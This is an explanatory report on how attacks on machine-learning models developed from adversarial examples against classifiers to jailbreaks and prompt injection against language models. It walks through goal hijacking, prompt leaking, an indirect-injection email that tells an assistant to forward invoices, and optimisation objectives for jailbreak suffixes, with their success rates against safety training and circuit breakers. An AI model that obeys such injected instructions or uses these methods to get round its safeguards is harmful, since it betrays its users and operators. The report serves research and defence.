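# Attacks on language models beyond misclassification: how attackers' goals widened from wrong labels to arbitrary harmful outputs

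## What did an attacker want from a classifier?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. For most of the field's history, the target was a classifier, a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A classifier might label an email as spam or legitimate, a file as malware or harmless, or a road sign as a stop sign or a speed limit sign. An attacker who fools a classifier gets a wrong label, which researchers call a misclassification. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write free text, and some can also operate other software. An attacker may want a language model to give instructions that its developer trained it to withhold, reveal private data it is handling, or take an action such as making a payment. Researchers carried over much of their vocabulary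 and some of their ways of measuring success from classifiers to language models, so this report starts with classifiers.

### The spam filter

A simple spam filter scores each email by adding up the weights of its words, plus a constant. A program learns the weights from thousands of emails that people have already marked as spam or legitimate. Words that appear mostly in spam get positive weights, and words that appear mostly in legitimate mail get negative ones. The score is g(x) = w·x + b, where x is the list of word counts, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. If g(x) is above zero, the email goes to the spam folder. The filter is a linear classifier because it only adds weighted counts and a constant.

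A spammer who knows which words count heavily towards a spam verdict can misspell them so that the filter no longer recognises them, or pad the message with words typical of honest mail. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of the field's first decade, dates the field's start to 2004. Dalvi and colleagues showed that year, as Lowd and Meek did soon afterwards, that a few such changes could get spam past a linear filter and leave the message readable. The review also corrects the many papers that put the start at 2014, when attacks on image recognition became famous.

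Spammers and defenders adapted to each other for years. In 2005 spammers began to put their message inside an attached picture, where text filters couldn't read it. Defenders responded by checking pictures against fingerprints of known spam and by using software to extract text from images. Spammers then added random noise to the pictures, much as websites distort letters to keep bots out, and defenders began using classifiers that learn from visual features.

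To make a sale, the spammer always needed the filter to label the advertisement "legitimate" and the advertisement to still make sense to whoever opened it.

### Two formulas

Researchers turned this kind of contest into a precise problem. Write f for the classifier, x for an input, y for its true label and d for the change the attacker makes. The untargeted objective is:

find d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε such that f(x + d) ≠ y.

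Any wrong label will do. The targeted objective names the label t that the attacker wants:

find d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε such that f(x + d) = t, where t ≠ y.

The altered input x + d is an adversarial example. For a filter with two labels, the targeted and untargeted objectives are the same, but for an image classifier with a thousand labels, the targeted one is much stricter. Researchers measure the size of the change, ‖d‖, as the largest change to any single pixel, the sum of all the changes, the number of pixels altered, or the ordinary straight-line distance. One typical rule lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, an example from *Position*, a critical paper on the state of the field by Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026).

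The limit ε matters because the formulas compare the classifier's output with y, the label of the original picture, so they count errors correctly only if y is also the right label for the altered picture. If an attacker repaints a picture of a cat until it really shows a dog, and the classifier outputs "dog", the classifier is right and the attack has failed. Keeping the change small keeps y correct, so nobody has to label the altered images. A program can run the attack on any number of test images, compare the two labels for each and report the share the classifier got wrong.

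### The founding experiments

Before 2013, research on evading a trained classifier had dealt mostly with linear filters and a few other simple models. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, gave a method for more complicated ones, including small neural networks. Their target was a detector of malicious PDF files, which counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords occurred in a file. The attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and looks for the file x with the lowest suspicion score:

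minimise g(x) subject to distance(x, x⁰) ≤ D.

The search uses gradient descent. At each step the program finds the direction that lowers the score fastest, moves a little that way, and pulls back if it has passed the limit D. Deleting objects from a PDF tends to corrupt it, so the attack could only add keywords, and D was the number of additions allowed. Five to ten additions almost always got a file past a linear classifier. An attacker without access to the detector's internals did nearly as well by training a copy on just 100 files labeled by the real detector, then attacking the copy.

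Neural networks seemed much harder to evade at first. This was partly because their score was almost flat far from the boundary between the two classes, so gradient descent had no slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew files towards regions where legitimate files cluster, the attack succeeded more often. The limit D represented the attacker's effort and the need to keep the payload intact. A spammer, for example, can change only so many words before the message stops making sense. Later image research used the limit to keep changes invisible, which wasn't necessary here.

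Work on image classifiers introduced changes that people could not see. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied deep image-recognition networks and coined the term "adversarial example". They reversed the targeted objective by fixing a wrong label l and searching for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l. The changed pictures looked the same as the originals to people, but a network labelled a variety of them "ostrich". Many of the changed pictures also fooled networks with a different design or different training data.

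A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation that needs little more than the spam filter's arithmetic. Adding a change η to the input x of a linear score w·x moves the score by w·η. If no entry of η may be larger than ε, the attacker moves the score most by changing every entry by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so η = ε·sign(w). With n entries and weights of average size m, the score moves by εmn. Longer inputs increase n while ε stays the same. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Suppose the average weight size is 0.01 and ε is 0.007. Changing each number then shifts the score by only 0.00007, but changing all of them shifts it by about 10.5.

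Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers make them close to linear because such networks are easier to train. On that basis they proposed an attack that takes a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here J measures how badly the model, with parameters θ, does on input x when the right answer is y, and ∇ₓJ is the direction in which small changes to the input make J grow fastest. On handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the pixel range, one network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Adversarial training, on a mixture of clean and attacked images, reduced the error rate for that kind of network to 17.9%. Training on randomly disturbed digits left the error rate at 86% or higher, so the improvement came from training on changes in the worst-case direction.

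Those results are more than ten years old, but the problem remains. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a standard taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes many proposed defences that stronger attacks later broke. Adversarial training and formal verification have held up, as has randomised smoothing, which takes the most likely prediction when random noise disturbs the input. However, adversarial training and smoothing reduce accuracy, and formal verification needs a great deal of computation. Rando and colleagues judge that even robustness to small changes, which they call a toy problem, remains largely unsolved in 2026.

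### Whether anyone needed the change to be small

Researchers presented much of their work on defences as security research. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined that claim in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found much the same rules in well over fifty papers. The attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data, may change it by at most ε, and wins if the classifier mislabels it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues then looked for a real product or service whose attackers would be limited to changes that no human could notice, but did not find a compelling example.

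The favourite example in the literature was a stop sign with subtle markings that make a self-driving car misread it. But an attacker who wants a crash can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which is more reliable and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a copyright detector, but can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, because viewers know the stream is illegal and will accept a worse picture. A spammer writes the message from scratch and so has no original to stay close to. These attackers must still preserve the content they need, so the stream has to show the fight and malware has to run.

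Gilmer and colleagues backed the argument with a small experiment on the leading defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken under the usual rules. They changed only background pixels, by any amount, and the defended model misclassified every image even though the digits were still easy to read. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well, taking a median of six queries to the model to find an error.

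Later evidence from the field supports this. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a case in which US prosecutors say a New Jersey man wore wigs to get fake driving licences past a face-recognition check, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

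The small-change rules have some merit. Goodfellow, who also co-wrote the critique, and his colleagues intended them as a toy problem that would be easy to score, hoping solutions would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best solutions amounted to optimising the score directly, and they seemed not to carry over. Rando and colleagues treat resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient, since a classifier that fails on imperceptible changes is unlikely to cope with visible ones. This is a reasonable argument for a minimum standard, but it does not justify the papers that presented that minimum as protection against real attackers.

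In their critique, Gilmer and colleagues assume that an attacker succeeds by causing a labelling error, an assumption that mattered a good deal later. They warn that if the attacker has an easier route that needs no such error, the game may leave out something about the system's security. In their example, a stop sign is lying on the ground, and a car can drive through the junction without its classifier mislabelling anything.

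### Attacks that left the labels alone

Adversarial examples were the best-known branch of the older field, but some other branches had nothing to do with wrong labels. NIST's taxonomy has a separate part for predictive AI, which covers classifiers and models that predict a number. That part sorts attacks by which property of the system the attacker violates, using three long-standing categories from computer security.

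| Goal | What the attacker achieves | Attacks on predictive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The model's predictions serve the attacker | Adversarial examples, targeted poisoning, backdoors |
| Availability | Other people cannot get timely, reliable service | Poisoning that ruins the model, inputs that waste energy and time |
| Privacy | Restricted information leaks out | Reconstruction of training data, membership inference, model theft |

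Poisoning means tampering with the training data or with the model itself. Researchers demonstrated it in 2006 on software that generates signatures for computer worms, and in 2008 on spam filters. A poisoner may want one specific email to get through, which is an integrity goal, or may want to make the filter so unreliable that its owner switches it off. A backdoor is behaviour planted during training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so the attacker usually needs to influence both the training data and the later inputs. Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a given record was in the training data, which is serious if the data came from a clinic's patients.

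Attacks that waste computation can succeed while every label stays correct. The inputs they use are usually called sponge examples. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), which extends the idea to spiking neural networks, a brain-inspired design, reports that the first sponge examples raised energy use and delay about thirtyfold on language-processing models. It also reports that a single input increased a commercial translation service's response time from around a millisecond to several seconds.

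Model theft is the clearest case of an attacker wanting something other than misclassification. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied companies that charged customers to query a model but kept the model itself secret. Most of these services returned a confidence value along with each label. For logistic regression, a standard type of classifier, that value is 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)) for an input x, and inverting the formula gives a linear equation in the unknown weights w and constant β. A model with d input features has d + 1 unknowns, so an attacker can very likely solve for all of them with d + 1 random queries.

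The attack worked on live services, against models the researchers had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. Copying a digit-recognition model on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Copying a decision tree on the service of a smaller company, BigML, took 4,013 queries by a different method. In each case the copy agreed with the original on every input tested. BigML charged some customers as little as ten cents per thousand queries. Hiding the confidence values gave only partial protection, because attackers could still copy models from labels alone, using up to 100 times as many queries. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a thief might want the copy to avoid fees, to learn about the training data, or to prepare adversarial examples in private, which is the only one of these goals that involves causing a wrong label.

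Attackers of classifiers therefore already wanted more than misclassification, and Biggio and Roli were grouping attacks under integrity, availability and privacy in 2017. Still, because a classifier doesn't write text, an attack could affect or reveal only its labels, parameters, training data or running costs. For generative AI, which includes language models, NIST adds a goal that is not on its list for predictive AI. It calls this goal misuse enablement, which means getting around the limits that a system's owner has set on its use.

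### Language models, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of them at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, then adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Any single step looks like classification, with the vocabulary as the list of labels. The repetition is what makes the difference. If x is the starting text and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ are the tokens of the output, the probability of the whole output is a product of n factors:

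p(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁).

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible outputs of 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but others include working programs, love letters and forged invoices.

The starting text is the prompt, and in a commercial product it often has several authors. The operator, the business that runs the product, writes a system prompt with instructions, such as to discuss only an airline's flights. The user types a message. The software around the model may then add search results, web pages or emails. Special markers separate these parts, but the model receives them all as one sequence of tokens. Only training makes it tend to treat the operator's instructions differently from a sentence in an email.

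That training comes in stages. The model first learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and it absorbs what the text contains, including material on fraud and weapons. Later stages teach it to follow instructions and be useful. They include safety training, which uses example answers and scores on the model's own answers to teach it to decline harmful requests, a response called a refusal. The model learns to refuse much as a spam filter learns its weights, but it generally retains the knowledge it would have used to answer.

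A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Anyone harmed is usually outside the conversation. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. The attacker can be a user who overrides an airline's system prompt to get free help with homework, or a stranger whose victim is the user. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message might contain an instruction to forward all invoices to an outside address. This is an indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives in material that the model reads. Forwarding invoices breaks no rule about harmful content, and the user might well ask for it another day. It is an attack here only because the instruction came from the attacker, which the text of the output does not show.

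## When did attackers first seek more than a wrong label?

In 2016 Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after hostile users got it to send racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers, as Perez, Huang and colleagues recount in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). Those users wanted Tay to produce offensive text rather than a wrong label. Researchers published a series of experiments with similarly broad goals between 2018 and 2022, all before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.

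A chatbot differs from a classifier in three ways: it writes text instead of picking from a short list, it can do many tasks, and it follows instructions in its input. People often conflate these differences when they explain why attackers' goals widened. The early experiments help to separate them because most of the targeted systems had only one or two of these features.

### A chosen phrase from a speech recogniser

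A speech recogniser performs one task, but it can output any sentence. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural network that turns recordings into text. DeepSpeech splits a recording into 50 frames per second and computes a probability for each letter, the space and a blank symbol in every frame. A decoding step then turns those probabilities into a phrase. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters.

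Given a recording x and a target phrase t, the attacker looks for the quietest added sound d that produces the phrase:

minimise loudness(d) relative to x, such that C(x + d) = t.

Carlini and Wagner applied the targeted objective from image research to speech recognition, with a phrase in place of the label. They took 100 recordings, chose ten wrong phrases for each, and added sound to make the system transcribe the recording as the chosen phrase. They counted only exact matches as successes, and every attempt succeeded. The added sound was on average 31 decibels quieter than the original, roughly the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. They also altered clips of classical music so that the system transcribed them as speech, and altered speech so that the system transcribed it as silence.

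Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker gains little from an untargeted attack here, since it may only misspell a word in a transcript. A chosen phrase is more useful because other software may act on it, as a voice assistant acts on a spoken command. Their attack was still far from practical. It needed complete knowledge of the network and about an hour of computing per example, and it fed the sound file straight to the network. A year later, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) reported in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that people could easily hear the changes made by existing attacks, and that those attacks failed when played through the air. Their own version was effectively inaudible and still succeeded every time with full sentences, though they tested it against room noise only in simulation.

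Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) attacked a speech classifier in *Did you hear that?*, which appeared in the same month as Carlini and Wagner's paper. Like Carlini and Wagner, they added faint noise to recordings, and they got the label they wanted in 87% of attempts. Their attacker could choose only from the classifier's labels, while an attacker of DeepSpeech could choose any sentence, but this difference comes only from DeepSpeech's richer output. An attack on DeepSpeech still succeeds by causing an error, because every recording of speech has a correct transcription.

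### A new task for an image classifier

In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) described an attacker who wants a model to correctly perform a task the attacker chooses. They took six networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories and made them do other tasks without altering the networks. They called this attack adversarial reprogramming.

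One of the tasks was counting. The attacker places a small picture containing one to ten white squares in the middle of a larger image, and fills the border with a pattern of coloured pixels. The pattern is the same for every picture. The attacker also decides in advance what the network's labels will stand for, so that "white shark" means three squares and "ostrich" means ten. To find the pattern W, a program solves

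minimise −log p(h(y) | picture + W) + λ‖W‖²,

averaged over many example pictures. Here y is the right answer to the new task, h(y) is the label that stands for it, and the λ term penalises large pixel values so that the pattern also works on new pictures. Nothing requires the pattern to be small or hard to see.

The reprogrammed networks counted correctly on 97.6% to 99.99% of pictures, classified handwritten digits with 95% to 97.5% accuracy, and sorted small photographs into ten new categories with 59% to 69% accuracy. Adversarial training, one of the few defences that have held up against small changes, made almost no difference to accuracy on the digits.

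Reprogramming depends on a model being nonlinear, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues explained ordinary adversarial examples by models' near-linearity. In a linear model, the border adds the same amount to a label's score whatever the picture shows, so it can push the model towards one label but cannot change how the model processes the picture. The network's training also matters. When Elsayed and colleagues gave six networks random weights, five scored between 10% and 45% on the digit task, where guessing would score about 10%, and the sixth reached 93%. Trained networks scored about 97% even after the researchers scrambled the digits' pixels so that they no longer looked like pictures of anything. This suggests that a network trained for one task contains computation that an attacker can use for quite different ones, although *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) still called it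 largely a mystery when and why the method works.

Elsayed and colleagues suggest that an attacker would gain free computing or a way to do work the provider forbids. For example, a spammer might use a photo service's classifier to solve the picture puzzles that keep bots from opening accounts. The tasks in the experiments were worth much less, since anyone can train a small network to read digits. Finding a border also took up to 300,000 optimisation steps and full access to the target. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) later extended the method to text, and *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes versions that need only query access to the model. It also reports that reprogramming has a benign use, because it can beat ordinary retraining when data for the new task is scarce.

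### Abusive text from language models

Attackers of early text generators wanted particular kinds of content. *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models* (2018) searched for inputs that made dialogue models give hostile or unhelpful replies. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues used one search method on three kinds of model, which makes the goals easy to compare. The method finds a trigger, a short run of tokens that has the desired effect when attached to almost any input.

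A three-word trigger cut a film-review classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The second target was a model that answers questions by copying a phrase from a paragraph. Triggers made it give the attacker's chosen answer for 32% to 48% of questions, depending on the type of question. The third target was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019. A good language model continues whatever the user has written, so no trigger could force the same sentence after every input. Wallace and colleagues therefore aimed for similar content rather than an exact output, using thirty racist statements they had written as examples. They read 100 outputs and found that 98% were racial or offensive and 63% contained an explicitly racist statement. The same trigger worked on a version of GPT-2 three times as large, where 58% of outputs were explicitly racist.

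An attacker could use such a trigger to make someone else's product publish abuse, and could share the trigger with people who had no technical skill. The old definition of success also did not fit this experiment, because a half-finished sentence has no single correct continuation. The researchers had no true label y to compare with the output, so they had to read the text and judge it. GPT-2 had no safety training, so the attack did not have to overcome a refusal.

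Perez and colleagues at DeepMind automated both the attack and the judging. They targeted a chatbot they had made by giving Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a written introduction to the conversation. They also used Gopher to write half a million ordinary questions for the chatbot, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for each offensive reply. This raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the same word, so most of them exploited a single weakness.

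The researchers were testing the chatbot to find its faults before release, but an attacker could run the same search to get fluent questions that no filter for gibberish would catch. The goal was also easy to change by replacing the classifier or the instructions to the model that wrote the questions. Other runs drew out private training data, and real people's phone numbers that the chatbot gave as its own. The counts of harmful replies depend on the classifier, which Perez and colleagues warn can miss harmful replies and flag harmless ones. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), a survey, still lists attacks written by language models and attacks found by reinforcement learning among its standard types.

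### Control of someone else's prompt

By 2022 companies were building products on GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, by adding an instruction, such as to correct the grammar, to each customer's text. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, showed that a customer could override the instruction by typing another one. They studied two goals, which they called goal hijacking, where the attacker makes the product print a string of the attacker's choice, and prompt leaking, where the attacker makes it reveal the company's instruction.

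Perez and Ribeiro tested simple handwritten attacks on 35 prompts from OpenAI's examples page. Hijacking, which gives the attacker control of another company's product, succeeded in up to 58.6% of attempts with a hostile string and 70% with a harmless one. Leaking, which reveals instructions that the company may regard as a trade secret, succeeded in up to 23.6%. Either attack can succeed without producing harmful or false output.

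Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) states that the company had already reported prompt injection to OpenAI privately, on 3 May 2022. The versions of GPT-3 from that time are long out of date, but the weakness remains. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats, still treats hijacking and leaking as the two standard forms of direct prompt injection.

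### Was broad functionality the cause?

| Attack | Richer output? | Many tasks? | Follows instructions? | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, speech recogniser | Yes | No | No | Any chosen phrase |
| Elsayed and colleagues, image classifiers | No | Only when reprogrammed | No | Computing for a new task |
| Wallace and colleagues, GPT-2 | Yes | To some extent | Not trained to | Abusive text |
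| Perez and colleagues, Gopher chatbot | Yes | Yes | Partly, through its prompt | Offensive replies, private data |
| Perez and Ribeiro, GPT-3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Control of a product, its hidden prompt |

DeepSpeech only transcribed speech, yet attackers could make it produce any sentence, so broad functionality cannot be the whole reason attackers' goals widened. But it does make a successful attack more valuable, because the attacker may get any work a general-purpose model can do rather than only a transcript.

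Two later experiments compared narrow and general models on the same task. Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, gave translation systems questions to translate, with an added instruction to answer them instead. General-purpose language models were especially vulnerable to this plain instruction, answering 46% of the time, compared with 26% for language models specialised for translation and 14% for commercial online translators. On questions without the added instruction, the rate was 6% or 7% for all three. The general models translated these questions about as well as the online services, so poor translation does not explain the gap. The gap narrowed when the attack imitated a finished translation followed by a new task. The general models then answered 39% of the time, the specialised models 31% and the online translators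 32%.

Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, looked more directly at instruction following. They trained three models that had never been trained to follow instructions to summarise product reviews. Injected instructions succeeded on average 10%, 11% and 25% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, followed the injected instructions every time after the same summarisation training. However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of instruction training, because GPT-3.5 was far larger and had also written the summaries that the researchers used to train and score all the models. Suri and McCrae found that better summarisers were easier to hijack, while Miceli-Barone and Sun found a weak tendency in the opposite direction among translators.

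A hijack doesn't require a model trained to follow instructions either. The documentation for garak, a tool that scans language models for weaknesses, shows that in one type of test GPT-2 printed an attacker's string in about one in five outputs, though some of that may be simple copying. Suri and McCrae also found that their narrow models sometimes obeyed commands, which they attribute to how-to guides and tutorials in the models' original training text. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey, likewise sorts attacks by the ability they exploit, with separate groups for text completion, instruction following and general skills such as reasoning in several languages.

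None of these experiments varies instruction following while holding breadth fixed, so they don't show how much each contributes. The effect on the attacker's effort is clearer, since the attacks on DeepSpeech and the image classifiers required access to the network's internals and long computation, while Perez and Ribeiro needed only a sentence of plain English.

### Why text attacks had simpler goals

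Most research on attacking text models nevertheless targeted classifiers until about 2023. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced an automated search for strings that make safety-trained chatbots start to comply with harmful requests. They asked why nobody had managed this before, since their search changed existing methods only slightly.

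Zou and colleagues tentatively suggest that earlier researchers had worked on simpler problems, such as fooling text classifiers, where the main difficulty was changing the text without changing its true class. Fooling a classifier with gibberish proves little, because gibberish has no clear right label. But an attacker seeking bomb-making instructions from a chatbot can add any text to the prompt, because no addition makes it acceptable for the chatbot to give them. They add that extracting harmful content perhaps became a reasonable goal only once models were powerful enough to produce it.

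Wallace and colleagues are a partial exception because they had used gibberish to make GPT-2 produce racist text four years earlier. But an attacker could get little from GPT-2 beyond abusive text, which fits the point about powerful models. Zou and colleagues also give a technical reason. A program can follow the gradient by changing a pixel slightly, but it has to replace a token outright, and earlier automated searches over tokens had mostly failed against safety-trained models.

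## How is an attacker's goal defined when the output is free text?

An automated search needs a score to optimize, so the attacker has to write the goal as a formula. This is easy for a classifier with 1,000 labels, because each input has only 999 wrong answers and the attacker can list them all and run a separate attack for each. A language model has too many harmful replies to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens, so even if only one in 10⁴⁰⁰ were harmful, there would be about 10⁷⁰ harmful replies.

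The untargeted goal of causing any output except the right one is unsuitable for free text. Most requests have many good replies, and replacing a word with a synonym often gives another. Nearly all other strings are gibberish, which is no use to an attacker. Researchers therefore have to define which outputs count as a success, and their definitions range from a single string to an average over everything the model might write.

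### From one string to an average score

Write x for the attacker's request, s for the text that the attacker attaches to it, and x⊕s for the two joined together. The model gives reply y with probability p(y | x⊕s). The strictest objective names an exact target string t:

minimise −log p(t | x⊕s).

Carlini and Wagner used much the same objective on a speech recogniser. A program can check for success by comparing the output with the target string. Zou and colleagues got Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023, to output 88 of 100 harmful target strings exactly, while the best earlier method they tried succeeded on 25.

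They considered this a useful stress test but a poor objective for an attack. It requires one particular answer when many others would serve the attacker, including some that the model would be more likely to write. Text that makes the model produce one string also doesn't help with a different request. Long strings are improbable even when the attack makes each token likely. If the model gives each of 100 target tokens a probability of 0.9, sampling will produce the whole string about once in 38,000 tries.

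Zou and colleagues therefore targeted only an opening, a, in which the model agrees to the request and restates it:

minimise −log p(a | x⊕s).

The attack aims for an opening that agrees to the request and restates it, on the reasoning that a model that has started by agreeing will probably go on to answer. The opening includes the request because an attacker who aimed only for the word "Sure" could get it by changing the subject and asking for a joke. The same form of opening suits almost any request, so one piece of added text can work for many requests. The attack drew out 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna.

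However, the probability of an opening is the total probability of every reply that starts with it, as Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, point out:

p(a | x⊕s) = Σ p(a⊕c | x⊕s), summed over all continuations c.

Harmful answers are among those continuations, but so are jokes, late refusals and replies that stop after the first sentence.

A looser objective accepts any harmful reply. A judge J reads the request and the reply, and gives J(x, y) = 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. If f(x⊕s) is the model's reply, the attacker wants to

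find s such that J(x, f(x⊕s)) = 1.

*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a change to a harmful prompt, one the model originally refused, that moves the reply into a set of unsafe responses. This resembles the untargeted objective, since any response in the set counts as a success. But nobody can list the whole set, so in practice it contains whatever the judge labels unsafe, including its mistakes. A yes-or-no verdict on finished text also gives a search little guidance, because the verdict stays at 0 until an attempt succeeds.

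The last objective averages the judge's score over all the replies the model might give:

maximise E[J] = Σ p(y | x⊕s) · J(x, y), summed over all replies y.

With a yes-or-no judge, E[J] is the probability that a sampled reply is harmful. With a judge that gives scores between 0 and 1, E[J] also reflects how harmful the replies are. Suppose one piece of added text makes the agreeing opening 60% likely but a harmful reply only 2% likely, while another makes the opening 5% likely and a harmful reply 30% likely. A search for the text that makes the opening most likely would keep the first, although the second is far more useful to the attacker. But E[J] has 10⁴⁷⁰ terms, too many to add up, so the attacker has to estimate it from a few samples. Early in a search, nearly all of these samples are refusals that score 0.

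### Agreement without an answer

Zhu and colleagues measured how often a model starts by agreeing to a harmful request but then doesn't fulfil it. They ran 800 attacks using Zou and colleagues' method on four open models, Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, and reviewed the replies manually. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model, but in different ways. Llama-2, the oldest, refused outright 72% of the time, while Gemma-2 did so only 4% of the time and usually gave a reply that was incomplete or didn't answer the request. In one example, a model asked how to plant a bomb on a plane agreed to help, then gave advice about sowing seeds.

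Even when the search worked better, the failure rate stayed above 80%. As the loss (the quantity that the search minimises) fell, outright refusals became rarer but useless answers became more common. Zhu and colleagues then wrote the agreeing opening into the model's reply themselves, which is the result a perfect search would produce, but the success rate was not much higher. They suspect that developers had trained newer models on the familiar openings, so that the models avoided them or used them but did not go on to comply.

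These models are now old, but the mismatch persists. *TACS* (2026) reports that the loss falls steadily during a search, while the success rate stays low for a long time and then rises in irregular bursts. An attack can also succeed while its loss is still high. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) notes that in attacks on classifiers, an example usually adds little loss once the attack on it has worked. The loss on a target string, however, may stay above zero after a jailbreak succeeds, so the search can waste effort on requests that the model already answers.

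Changes in safety training make the opening of a response even less informative. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a training method, used for GPT-5, that replaces the choice between answering and refusing. It penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards any help the model can give safely. A model trained this way may agree to a request and then provide only general, safe information.

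### Repairs to the objective

One repair keeps the idea of an opening but chooses it more carefully. Llama-3 usually begins its answers with "Here" rather than "Sure", so insisting on "Sure" made the search harder for no benefit. Zhu and colleagues looked for openings that each model was likely to produce and that usually led to a full answer. They also let the search accept any opening from a small set A:

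minimise −log Σ p(a | x⊕s), summed over the openings a in A.

On Llama-3, the success rate rose from 13% to about 54%. When the search wrote the entire prompt instead of only adding to it, the rate rose from 14% to 80%. Zhu and colleagues note that none of the replies contained materially harmful information beyond what is already on the internet.

*TAO-Attack* (2026) takes another approach and adds a penalty for refusals that come after the opening. If r is a typical refusal and α sets the size of the penalty, the search minimises

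−log p(a | x⊕s) + α · log p(r | x⊕s⊕a).

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) argues that no fixed set of opening phrases can guarantee a harmful answer, so it draws new targets from the model's replies in each round.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, optimised the average judge score instead. In their example of how targeting an opening can fail, an attack on Gemma 1.1 made the agreeing phrase more than 60% likely, but the model then completed the reply harmlessly. They call the older objective inconsistent because a better score on it does not necessarily mean a stronger attack, so even a perfect search could fail.

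Their method samples several replies, has a judge score them, and changes the added text to make the higher-scoring replies more likely and the others less likely. Because early samples are nearly all harmless, it includes the agreeing opening among the examples it learns from. The table gives success rates on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set.

| Model | Search for an agreeing opening | Search for a high average judge score |
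|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B with a circuit breaker | 2% | 23% |

A circuit breaker is a defence that trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down as it starts to produce harmful text. This defence looked almost perfect under the old objective. Geisler and colleagues raised the attack's success rate further, to 50%, on requests for which they could start from harmful replies already obtained from the undefended model. Some of the improvement in the table may come from exploiting the judge's errors, since the same judge guided the search and scored the results, but Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic sign of this in randomly chosen examples.

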